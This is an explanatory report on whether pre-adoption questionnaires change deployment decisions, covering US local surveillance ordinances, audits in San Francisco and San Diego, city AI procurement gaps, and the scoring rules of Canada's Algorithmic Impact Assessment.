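# Do pre-adoption questionnaires change decisions about deploying AI systems?

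## What pre-adoption questionnaires are and how to tell whether they work

A pre-adoption questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that an organization must answer before it buys, uses or releases a system. Police departments in some US cities fill one in before they buy license plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles' plates, with the time and place, in a searchable database. Canadian federal departments fill one in before they use software to help decide a benefit claim or an immigration case. AI companies work through a list of tests before they release a model. The idea behind all of these is that people who have to write down a system's purpose, risks and safeguards will make better decisions about whether and how to use it.

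Even supporters worry that the questionnaires are just paperwork. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns for such laws, warns that elected bodies may become "mere rubber stamps". It is hard to tell from the records whether a review changed a decision, because the change may not have been recorded, and even a review with a long record may have had no effect.

### Three families of questionnaire

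A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires a city department to publish an impact report, and usually get the elected council's approval, before it acquires or uses surveillance technology. The report covers the tool's purpose, cost, data and effects on rights. It comes with a use policy, which sets binding rules for that tool. The American Civil Liberties Union's template for cities, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), requires a department to answer, in effect, what harm the technology might do to civil liberties and civil rights, and what specific measures will prevent it.

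The department that wants the tool writes the report, and the council decides. In some cities, an advisory board first reviews the report and recommends a decision. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, a 2021 review from a Harvard research center, found independent review in only four of sixteen laws, those of Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco and Seattle. Oakland's board consists of volunteer residents with an interest in privacy. By EFF's count, thirteen of the fifteen members of San Francisco's board are department heads, who may hesitate to turn down a colleague.

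An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire on the risks of an automated decision system, completed before the system goes into use. The standard example is Canada's federal version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions on risk and 41 on safeguards. One question, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), is "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?", with four answers from "reversible" to "irreversible". A senior official in the program that will use the system is responsible for the answers, which produce an impact level from I to IV. Outside experts must review systems at level II or above. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025,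 systems at levels I and II need no further approval, level III systems need approval from the department's deputy head, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

No score on the Canadian form rules out deploying a system. A high score means stricter safeguards and sign-off from someone more senior. The wording also favors deployment. One question is about the consequence of not deploying the system, and the preset answers all describe bad outcomes, such as slower service or higher costs. A respondent who thinks little would happen has to tick "Other" and explain.

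A release checklist is the set of tests and conditions that an AI company or a law requires before the company makes a model available. A typical question is whether the model could give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. The company's staff run most of the tests and write up the answers. An internal safety group reviews them, sometimes with outside testers, and executives decide whether to release the model.

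The families of questionnaires differ most in how separate the person who answers is from the person who decides. A police chief who answers one has no vote on the council that decides. Under the 2023 text, a Canadian official with a low-scoring system can both sign the assessment and put the system into service. An AI company decides whether to deploy its system based on its own answers, unless a law gives someone else a say.

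### How a model ordinance works

Surveillance ordinances have the most elaborate procedure, and the ACLU's 2024 bill lays it out step by step.

1. A department must go to the council before it applies for a grant, solicits proposals, acquires or borrows a surveillance tool, or puts an existing tool to a new use.
2. The department submits an impact report and a use policy. The policy has to cover permitted and prohibited uses, how long data is kept, who else may see it, audits and complaints.
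3. Both documents stay on the city's website for at least 21 days. Then the council holds a public hearing.
4. The council can ask for revisions, reject the request or approve it. It may approve only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that the tool's use will not discriminate or fall unequally on any group.
5. Within twelve months, and every year after that, the department reports on use, data sharing, complaints, violations and cost. If the tool no longer meets the standard, the council must end its use or change the policy.

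Tools that a city already owns go through the same review. Departments have 120 days to start the process, and if the council has not approved a tool within 180 days of the submission, the department must stop using it. Anyone can sue over a violation.

Other versions differ in the details. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* (2014) gave the council 45 days to review the documents and the public 30 days. The group's 2020 template, in its *Surveillance Toolkit*, added a requirement that the council find that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective.

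### Where the ordinances came from and how far they have spread

ACLU affiliates in California wrote the 2014 template as part of a statewide campaign, and Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, turned the idea into the first law of its kind. Its Board of Supervisors gave final approval on June 21, 2016, according to the county's *Surveillance technology*. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the national ACLU, recalled in 2021 that federal grants were paying for more and more equipment at the time, and that police in almost every jurisdiction could buy it on their own and in secret.

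The national campaign, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), began on September 21, 2016. Its seventeen partners ranged from the NAACP to the Tenth Amendment Center, which exists to limit federal power. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* announced bills in eleven cities, though it lists twelve names. Seattle and Madison, both on the list, later passed laws. Milwaukee was also listed, but in March 2026 the ACLU of Wisconsin was still urging residents there to lobby for a law in *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*.

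By 2021 the ACLU had counted 21 laws, passed over about five years. In December 2026 the ACLU of Georgia's *Protect our Privacy* put the number at 26, covering nearly 18 million people, an increase of five laws in the following five years.

The ACLU's count includes New York City, whose more than eight million residents make up close to half of the people covered. But Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, pointed out that New York's council can only require the police to report on their tools and cannot refuse one. The number of laws depends on the definition. *New CCOPS on the Beat*, by the New York privacy group S.T.O.P., found at least 25 localities with some limit on or oversight of police surveillance as of January 2021, but only 15 ordinances of the CCOPS type.

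The counting will be harder still in Atlanta, where the council unanimously passed an ordinance in December 2026. Abusaid (2026), in *City of Atlanta passes surveillance regulation*, reported that several members wanted to do more. According to the ACLU of Georgia's reading shortly before the vote, only technologies in the highest of three risk tiers need a public hearing and council approval. License plate readers fall in the middle tier, where a department must write the report and the policy but does not need the council's vote.

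### What a review can lead to

A proposed system can meet six ends, and they leave very different traces.

| Result | What happens | Usual public trace | Did review change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never proposed | The department gives up the idea before it asks anyone outside | None | Yes, if it expected a hostile review |
| Withdrawn | The sponsor pulls a proposal it has already made | Perhaps an agenda item that disappears | Yes, if review was the reason |
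| Refused | The body with authority votes no | A recorded vote | Usually |
| Approved with conditions | Reviewers add limits on the system or its use | A revised policy | Yes, if the limits matter and are new |
| Delayed | The same system arrives later | Dates, for anyone who compares them | No, though the delay has a cost |
| Approved unchanged | The system goes ahead as proposed | A recorded vote | No |

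The number of refusals is a poor measure of whether a review works, because a department that knows its council will not usually spend months on a proposal that is bound to lose. Marlow wrote that the ACLU had "even noticed police internally rejecting the use of a surveillance technology" for fear of the public reaction during a review. He is an advocate for these laws and named no city or tool, so his remark is weak evidence of how often this happens. It is still plausible, and it would make refusals rarest where departments fear the council most. Outright bans also keep proposals from reaching a vote. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Cambridge all prohibit facial recognition, the tool most likely to be refused there, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the national association of criminal defense lawyers (NACDL).

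Suppose Cities A and B each consider 40 tools over several years. In City A, departments drop 10 because they expect the council to reject them, and the council approves the other 30. In City B, departments send all 40 to the council, which approves them all.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools considered | 40 | 40 |
| Dropped because departments expected refusal | 10 | 0 |
| Sent to the council | 30 | 40 |
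| Refused | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal rate | 0% | 0% |
| Decisions that review changed | 25% | 0% |

Review stopped a quarter of the tools in City A. In City B it was a formality, meaning that it left the decisions and their conditions as they would have been anyway. Anyone who saw only the council's votes would probably call both reviews formalities, because the votes were 30 approvals out of 30 in City A and 40 out of 40 in City B.

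High refusal rates and recorded concessions can mislead as well. A council might vote down ten tools that the city had no money to buy. A department that expects to be bargained down might ask to keep data for two years when it only wanted one, and the minutes would record a concession even though the department got what it wanted.

### The measure, and the numbers that are missing

From here on, the yardstick is the share of decisions that review changed:

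share changed = (dropped + refused + materially changed) ÷ all decisions considered

An outcome counts toward the numerator only if the review caused it. "Dropped" includes withdrawn proposals and ideas that never became proposals. A change is material if it alters what the system collects or does, where it operates, how long data is kept, who may see the data or which uses are allowed, but not if it only corrects the wording.

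The result depends heavily on the inputs. If City A would have dropped four of the ten tools anyway because they cost too much, the share falls to 6 ÷ 40, or 15%. If all ten count and the council also cut the data retention period for eight of the approved tools, the share rises to 18 ÷ 40, or 45%, although the refusal rate is zero in both cases.

Public records rarely supply these inputs. The ACLU's 2024 bill requires a yearly public count of requests, approvals, rejections and the times the council asked for modifications, but it doesn't require cities to separately count withdrawals or tools that a department considered and never proposed. The numerator therefore lacks what may be its largest part, and the denominator is too small. The count of modifications is also rough, because a corrected paragraph counts the same as a halved retention period, and changes that an advisory board or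 a city lawyer won before the papers reached the council are left out. Refusals are the one input that a city could report reliably, but they are the least informative.

Many cities have not published even that much. The Belfer Center found that fifteen of the sixteen laws it reviewed required annual reports, but it could locate the 2020 reports of only five jurisdictions. Fidler's 2020 study of fourteen laws classed seven places as active, four as inactive and two as too new to judge, and she could not verify the status of the last, Nashville. Her figures show whether anyone was carrying out the procedure. Review can't change anything unless someone does, but an active procedure may still be a formality.

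Canada's records are incomplete in a different way. Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes live, but the directive requires them to publish only the final results. If a department abandons a project after the first assessment, it doesn't have to publish anything about it. Departments also don't have to publish their earlier answers, which would let outsiders see what changed. AI companies tend to publish test results for the models they release and little about those they hold back.

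Even complete records would not show what a city, department or company would have decided without a questionnaire, because plans to use a tool can fail for other reasons. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Interrupting Surveillance in Silicon Valley and Beyond*, Santa Clara County's plan to buy a "stingray", a device that imitates a cell tower to intercept phones, collapsed after people asked what privacy rules would govern it. Public pressure was enough to stop the plan before the county passed its ordinance. In Texas, the city of Pflugerville canceled its contract with Flock, a seller of license plate readers, and only then adopted rules on AI and surveillance tools, as Leh (2026) reported in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*. If either ordinance had passed a year earlier, it would probably have been credited with the outcome.

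One partial remedy is to compare a department's first draft of a use policy with the version the council approved. The difference is a fair estimate of what review added, but it can be too low or too high. A department that knows the board will object to storing data for a year may write thirty days into its first draft, and the comparison will then miss the board's influence. If a department instead asks for more than it needs, the comparison will count the removal of the excess as an effect of review.

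A city council's review may also help keep a surveillance tool in use. The Belfer Center's review describes critics, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles, who want the CCOPS campaign to end because they think a formal procedure entrenches tools that cities should ban. If they are right, some tools survive because a council reviewed them, when protest would otherwise have ended their use. The share of changed decisions would miss this effect because it counts only changes away from what a department wanted. Detecting it would require comparing the tools that similar cities end up using with and without a council review.

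## Which systems must be reviewed and which escape

A review can change decisions only about the systems it covers. In the City A example, review stopped 10 of 40 tools, or 25%. If the city's police also use 60 tools that the law exempts, review stopped 10 of 100, or 10%. The rule for which departments must fill in the form can therefore matter more than the form's contents.

Tools can escape review in several ways. The law's definition may not cover them, or the agency that uses them may be exempt. Police may need them in an emergency, or the city may have owned them before the law passed. Some are free trials, gifts or purchases too small for anyone to check. San Francisco and San Diego have broad ordinances, but tools in both cities have escaped review in most of these ways.

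### Who decides what counts as surveillance

San Diego's definition looks hard to get around because it covers how a system is used as well as what it was intended for. San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) applies to any software or device "used, designed, or primarily intended" to observe, collect, analyze or share information that can be tied to a person or group. In 2016 the city approved streetlights with sensors for city planning, and police then used their video to investigate crimes without telling the public, Courthouse News reported. A definition based only on the purpose of the purchase would have missed the streetlights.

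The ordinance then lists 17 categories that don't count. Some are harmless, such as copy machines and parking sensors. The council added five of them in February 2024:

- security systems that protect city property, including fixed cameras
- dispatch systems and criminal-history databases
- databases that other government agencies run
- equipment for detecting hazardous materials
- software that police use to analyze data from approved or exempt tools

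The 2022 text let office equipment and software skip review only if the city would not use them for public surveillance or law enforcement. The 2024 amendments dropped that condition. Departments also no longer have to notify the city's Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, before applying for a grant to buy a tool.

The department that wants a tool is the first to judge whether it meets the definition, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). In December 2025 the police signed a contract for Flock Nova, software that combines investigative data from license plate readers, 911 calls and other sources. The city decided that the exemption for analysis software applied and did not tell the board, the council or the public. Residents learned of the contract from the press, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight*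 (2026).

Tim Blood, who chairs the board, did not dispute the decision but wanted members to have a say in close calls, because volunteers have no way of knowing what the city is buying. Councilmember Henry Foster III called the use of the exemption inappropriate. The mayor's office replied that the city follows the ordinance when it makes these decisions. The police say they are not using Flock Nova and do not plan to feed license plate data into it.

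Combining data from approved tools can reveal things about a person that no single source does, so the exemption's premise that analyzing such data adds nothing new is doubtful. The ordinance's own definition of surveillance mentions "combinations of data". A mistaken exemption is also very hard to catch, because a tool that a department judges exempt goes through no report, hearing or vote.

### The San Francisco audit

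The best evidence on how much escapes review is a San Francisco Controller's Office audit, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), of whether departments had complied with the city's 2019 ordinance. The audit covered use policies approved before November 9, 2023 and yearly reports for 2022 and 2023. The auditors checked the approval procedure for one technology in each of 11 departments, out of 22 with an approved policy. They checked yearly reporting for one technology in each of 12 departments with policies from 2021. They also interviewed city staff and studied the rules in San José, Portland and Santa Clara County.

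Both were convenience samples. The auditors did not pick departments at random, so the samples can reveal problems but not how common those problems are across the city. The audit's counts of tools are more reliable because they come from the city's inventory and exemption letters.

By August 2024 the city had approved 53 use policies. Another 31 technologies that it was already using when the law passed still had no approved policy, and 22 of those belonged to the police. Departments were supposed to submit policies for their older tools by December 27, 2019. The Committee on Information Technology, the city body that guides departments through the process, gave them 90 more days and never formally extended the deadline again. It blamed the delays on thin staffing, the pandemic and the need for legal review.

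Missing the deadline did not stop any department from using a tool, because the ordinance lets departments keep an older technology until the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, approves or denies a policy for it. A department can therefore avoid a refusal by never submitting a policy. The main pressure to submit one comes from lawsuits. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, complained about the missing police policies in June 2023 and took legal action in July 2024.

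The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's later *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2025) covers 142 technologies as of September 1, 2025. Sorting its lists by owner shows that progress has been lopsided.

| Stage of review | Police | Other departments |
|---|---|---|
| Board has approved a policy | 3 | 90 |
| Policy awaits the Board's vote | 3 to 9 | 5 to 11 |
| Draft under way | 1 | 10 |
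| No progress | 23 | 1 |

The Board had approved policies for at most a tenth of the police tools and at least four fifths of everyone else's. These shares are inexact because fourteen technologies await a vote under eight policies, three of them from the police. Of the 93 approved technologies, 36 are social media software at offices such as the Arts Commission and the Department of Early Childhood. The police tools with no progress include pole cameras, a biometric identification system and GrayKey, which extracts data from phones.

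The inventory lists nothing from the District Attorney or the Sheriff. California bars cities from passing laws that interfere with those officials' investigations and prosecutions, so San Francisco requires each of them only to explain in a letter how compliance would hinder that work. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the District Attorney's office and 22 at the Sheriff's. The exemption depends on who owns the tool, so GPS tracking is exempt when the Sheriff uses it but needs a policy when the police or the probation departments do.

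San Francisco voters exempted more police technology from review in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. The police no longer need an approved policy for body-worn cameras, public safety cameras, or drones used in vehicle pursuits, including facial recognition on the drones' video. Public safety cameras now need only the police chief's authorization. The police may also use any new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy, and keep using it until the Board decides, so the questionnaire for that technology comes after adoption.

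Everything else goes through the same process regardless of risk. The auditors note that a device that anonymously counts visitors entering a park goes through the same steps as a drone capable of facial recognition. The committee got no extra money to run the process and assigned one full-time employee to it. The auditors concluded that the city may be wasting effort on low-risk tools while it exempts high-risk ones.

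Their samples also showed less serious problems. Most departments skipped some of the ordinance's steps for approval, which did little harm because the Board's normal legislative process already made the proposals public. All 12 yearly reports came in on time, but some contained almost no information. In its drone report, the Fire Department stated only that it had used the drones according to policy.

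The Board of Supervisors rejected the main recommendation, to match oversight to risk, replying that the committee already took a risk-based approach in practice. It also said that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for consistency, which is close to what the auditors were objecting to. The City Administrator accepted the other five recommendations and promised to decide by June 2026 whether the committee needed more resources.

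### Emergency use

San Francisco lets a department use an unapproved tool when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The department must stop within seven days and report to the Board within 60 days. The auditors found six such reports, all from the police. Four were on time, one was 8 days late and one was 45 days late. Six emergency uses are few compared with the 48 exempt technologies and the 49 on the inventory without an approved policy, but six is a minimum. Nobody in the city tracks emergency uses centrally, so the auditors could count only the reports departments had chosen to post online.

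San Diego's clause covers more situations, including imminent danger of significant property damage, but it imposes more duties on the department afterwards. Staff must report the use to the council and the board immediately, stop using the tool when the emergency ends, and destroy data that is not relevant to the emergency or an investigation. Within 30 days they must return the tool or start the normal review, unless the council grants more time. This deadline addresses the most obvious abuse, which is keeping a tool that was borrowed for an emergency.

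### San José's sorting by risk

San José, which the auditors held up as a model, rates each proposed use before deciding how closely to review it. Its Digital Privacy Office looks at whether the use helps people or punishes them, whether the data is anonymous or identifies someone, and whether people are notified and can consent. Using anonymous data to plan youth programs would rate low, while using criminal records to detect illegal acts without notice would rate high.

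The office can usually approve a low-risk use with little review. For a mid-risk use, the department writes a use plan with the office, and the city posts it for public comment. High-risk uses also need in-person outreach, a full privacy review, and evaluation by the City Manager's Office and the City Council. San José had four full-time employees and one part-time employee for this work, while San Francisco had one employee.

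In San José, the people who rate a use are not the people who want it, which is an advantage over San Diego's arrangement. The office can reject a use or require changes to what data a department collects and how. The audit doesn't count how often the office has done either, and there seems to be no public tally. Council votes would not show rejections of low-risk or mid-risk uses. San José's procedure is therefore a good model for how to spend reviewers' time, but it does not yet provide evidence that review changes decisions.

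Outsiders have a limited role. The City of San José's Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force has up to ten members from business, nonprofits and the community, who advise on privacy policy and are required to meet only twice a year. They are unlikely to catch a use that the office has rated too low. Where a city draws the lines between tiers also matters. In Atlanta, license plate readers fall just short of needing a council vote.

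### San Diego's backlog

San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave departments one year to review all the surveillance tools the city already owned. They identified more than 300, and none had completed the process by July 2023, according to StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*. Chloe Madison, an adviser to Mayor Todd Gloria, told the council this was because every tool needed a community meeting in each of the nine council districts, or about 2,700 meetings in total.

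That figure assumes one tool per meeting. If departments had presented ten tools at a time, they would have needed 270 meetings. Wray (2023), in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*, reported that several council members favored grouping tools this way. The council voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026, a pace of seven or eight reviews a month. Without the extension, the city would probably have had to pause tools it used every day.

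At the same meeting the council excluded databases for internal administration. Government Technology noted that it was unclear how many of the 300 tools this removed. The amendments of February 2024 made a larger cut. Seth Hall of TRUST SD, a coalition that helped create the ordinance, called them "a wrecking ball".

In December 2025, San Diego police asked the city council to let them keep using 54 technologies it had previously approved, according to San Diego City Council's *The People's Business* (2025). Tamrat reported that the council agreed by 5 votes to 3. Eleven months later, the council withdrew its authorization of the license plate readers, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026).

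By July 2026, 24 tools in about 11 departments still had to be reviewed, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). Adding the 54 police technologies brings the total to 78, about a quarter of the original 300. The exemptions probably account for much of the difference. Approvals in other departments, mergers of similar items and retired equipment may account for the rest, but how much each contributed is unclear.

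The extension ran out on September 9, 2026, and the board had not begun reviewing the 24 tools. In July, the departments were still writing their documents, and the board expected to start by September. The August meeting did not take place, and the chair's notice, Blood (2026), in *Privacy Advisory Board*, set the next one for September 10, a day after the deadline. The board had agreed to work through the list department by department, beginning with the City Attorney's office, because members thought that was most efficient, although the ordinance requires it to rank older tools by their potential impact on civil rights and civil liberties.

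Since September 9, older tools have had to go through the same steps as new ones. The board has 90 days to act on a tool, after which staff can go straight to the council. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), the city must stop using an older tool if the council has not approved it within four meetings of first considering it. But that limit applies only once the council takes up the tool. The ordinance otherwise requires staff to submit at least one tool a month, and at that pace 24 tools would take two years. A department that is slow to submit its documents can probably keep using its tool in the meantime, unless someone sues.

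### Purchases that nobody reviews

Cities buy most of their AI from vendors, and many purchases never reach the staff who are supposed to check them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. In a full procurement, a city publishes its requirements, scores the proposals and negotiates a contract. The interviewees described several ways that cities acquire AI without going through this process.

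The most common reason systems escaped review was their low price. Below a set amount, which varies by city, an employee can buy something with a government purchasing card and no outside approval. One procurement director said the thresholds are meant to sort projects by risk, using cost as the measure. That may work for pencils and school buses, but it works badly for AI, because a free tool can do a lot of damage. One IT leader described an employee who used a free transcription service that might have passed residents' information to the vendor. His office saw few of the city's purchases below a five-figure sum.

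Donated systems can also skip procurement. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software. Cities also "piggyback" by joining a contract that another government has already negotiated. Several cities had added questions and contract terms about AI to their standard documents, but these often don't apply to piggyback purchases because nobody reopens the contract.

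Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review, run by IT staff, that can cover tools at any price. One of them built the review into its online purchasing system, and an employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI system. Most of the other cities had no such central system.

The study shows how tools get past review, but not how many do. The researchers found their first cities through professional contacts, and the sample leans toward large cities. Smaller cities have fewer specialists and may well catch fewer tools.

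Surveillance ordinances can cover free tools. San Diego requires council approval even for technology the city gets without paying, and San Francisco's inventory includes an approved policy for TweetDeck, marked as freeware. But free tools are hard to notice. San Francisco departments must answer a series of questions on whether an item counts as surveillance technology before they start an IT procurement. An employee who signs up for a free account online doesn't start a procurement and may never see the questions.

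### The case for exemptions and the reply

Some reviews in San Diego took agencies hundreds of hours, and Pegah Parsi, then the board's vice chair, said she spent up to 100 hours on the work in some months. One resident told the council that she had been one of five people at a meeting with two police officers. Mayor Gloria argued that the city could not let the ordinance "grind our city operations to a halt" (KPBS, 2024). Parsi and her colleagues still opposed the exemptions because the police might start using tools that the public would never hear about.

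The time that reviews take is a good reason to review low-risk tools lightly, as San José does, but a poor reason to exempt police tools, which are among the most sensitive that a city owns. San Francisco's reviewers could have saved far more time by handling 36 kinds of social media software in one short step than by exempting police tools.

Delay is a more serious objection, because the order of the steps can make a good review impossible. Wray reported that San Diego's board wanted to know more about vendors before making a recommendation, but staff needed the council's approval before they could engage vendors. A trial period would solve that problem. Proposition E goes much further, letting police use a new tool for a year and then keep using it until the Board decides. By then the department has probably trained its officers and come to rely on the tool, so rejecting it would mean taking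 away something already in use. A shorter trial with a fixed end date would give reviewers the same information with less pressure to approve.

Police and prosecutors also argue that disclosure would harm investigations. San Francisco's District Attorney and Sheriff wrote that the documents would help criminals avoid detection. The auditors suggested keeping sensitive details confidential while still requiring a use plan and monitoring reports. San Diego's ordinance similarly lets departments leave out information that would undermine the city's legitimate security interests. The need to keep some details secret therefore doesn't justify exempting a whole agency.

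Federal task forces are the hardest case. According to Cities Today, David Nisleit, then San Diego's police chief, said that federal agencies forbid task force members to disclose the surveillance technology they use, so a disclosure rule would force his officers to leave the task forces. A city cannot solve that problem with a confidential annex. The exemption covers officers only for their task force work, but it is now broader than Nisleit's reason for it, because the 2024 text defines a "federal taskforce" to include any collaboration between city employees and "federal or state employees".

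## How answers become a risk score in Canada

Canada's federal government assigns points to the answers on its questionnaire, and the total sets a system's impact level. In San José, privacy staff instead use their judgment to sort proposed uses into tiers.

The rules come from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Canadian government launched in March 2019. It covers systems that make or support an "administrative decision" and that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines this as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include whether a person gets a benefit or a government job, or may enter Canada. Software that only summarizes an office's internal documents would usually fall outside the directive.

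The directive exempts systems in test environments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the November 2024 draft of the latest amendments, treats a beta test as real use if its output affects real clients. Under that definition, a department could not try out a system on the public for a year before assessing it, although San Francisco's police can.

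### From points to an impact level

The 65 risk questions fall into six areas. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the questionnaire, gives each area a maximum score. The sample questions here paraphrase the 2025 wording.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | A question from the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the project attract intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits? |
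| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm keep learning while in use? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, immigration, hiring or another listed field? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How long could the effects of the decision last? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Will the system use personal information? |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The department divides its points by 169. A result of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

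The 41 mitigation questions have a separate maximum of 77 points. Ten of those are for consulting people inside and outside government, and 67 are for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures, such as an audit trail or a way to appeal. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score, and one that gets less deducts nothing. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points for the deduction. It can reach that without consulting anyone, because the other measures are worth 67.

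The weights can produce odd results. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, but zero in every other area, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is only Level II. No real system would score zero on data, but even the maximum data score would bring the total to 68%, which is Level III. To reach Level IV, the system would also need a dozen or more points for things like public scrutiny and a hard-to-explain algorithm.

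Respondents who don't know an answer are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, a department that knows little about a vendor's product can end up with a lower risk score than one that investigated it thoroughly. Some questions in the 2025 version, including the one on bias in the training data, let respondents tick "unsure" and explain why.

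### One system, two sets of safeguards

A system with 93 of the 169 risk points scores 55%. If the department earns 45 of the 77 mitigation points, or 58%, the system gets no deduction and stays in Level III.

Now suppose the department has better safeguards and earns 65 mitigation points, or 84%. The risk score falls by 15%, from 93 to about 79 points. That is 47% of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II. (Reading the 15% as percentage points would give 40%, which is also Level II.)

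The duties at each level, in the 2023 text of the directive, were as follows.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Explanation | General, on a website | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
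| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plan for outages | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

With the stronger safeguards, the department no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the approval of its deputy head, its most senior civil servant. It also no longer needs the training courses, the outage plan or the published description of the system. It still needs the expert review, the notice and the explanations to people who are refused.

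The 2024 draft added a public notice and basic training at every level, dropped the outage plan because another policy already covered it, and required an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the program, to approve systems at Levels I and II. But it kept the two most important differences between Levels II and III, the human decision and the deputy head's approval.

The deduction gives departments a reason to build safeguards early. A team with 57 mitigation points might add an audit trail to get past 62, and this incentive may be the questionnaire's strongest influence on how systems are designed. But it works only for systems that score a little above a cut-off, because the deduction moves a system down a level only if its risk score is between 26% and 29%, 51% and about 59%, or 76% and 88%. For example, a system at 65% stays in Level III however good its safeguards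 are.

Accepting an audit trail and an appeal process in place of a human decision-maker is also questionable, because they help people after a bad decision, while a human might prevent it. The official who claims the mitigation points also runs the program that benefits from the lower impact level.

### Limits that do not depend on the score

Even a system that scored all 169 points could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a list of unacceptable uses, to be set out in a separate directive and applied whatever a system scored. The examples included scoring people's social behavior, inferring emotions to judge someone's skills without human oversight, and police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. The government did not mention any bans when it summarized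 the main changes it made in June 2025, so it is unclear whether it adopted the list.

### Who checks the score

The main outside check on the answers is peer review, which starts at Level II. Under the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, reviewers check whether the documents behind the questionnaire support the answers and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. A good reviewer could catch a system that scored 48% but belongs in Level III.

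A system that scores 24% is at Level I and needs no peer review, so a department that understates a system's risks enough to land there also avoids the experts who might notice. The new approval duty for assistant deputy ministers doesn't fill this gap, because those officials are also responsible for the assessment.

Departments choose their own reviewers, who may be professors, nonprofit researchers, experts from other government bodies or paid contractors. Before the system goes live, the directive requires a department to consult the reviewer and publish the review or a summary, but not to follow the advice. The duty to publish is fairly recent. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a 2022 staff review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, found that departments did not have to release anything about completed peer reviews and that the rules did not specify when a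 review should happen.

### How many assessments departments have published

Departments must publish their final results on the government's open data site. The number of published assessments has grown slowly. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment existed, submitted by the Treasury Board itself. Bitar and colleagues counted five in 2022. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit research group, counted 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

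At least five more assessments came out between then and March 2026. The Open Government Portal dates the border agency's assessment of its Remote Reporting program, which uses a smartphone app and facial recognition, to November 2024. The immigration department then published assessments of a tool that matches medical and biometric records to applications, in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2025), and later of a model for study permit extensions, which the portal dates to November 2025. ESDC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) covers a tool for officers who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) covers an assistant for staff who handle federal employees' pay.

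That makes at least 27, if departments have not taken any down. The number in late 2026 is probably higher. The table sorts 19 of them by department.

| Department | Assessments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship | 7 | Work permits, visitor records, passports |
| Border Services Agency | 2 | Remote Reporting, customs revenue |
| Veterans Affairs | 2 | Mental health and disability benefits |
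| Employment and Social Development | 2 | Employment insurance workload, foreign worker requests |
| Public Health Agency | 1 | Proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN travel app |
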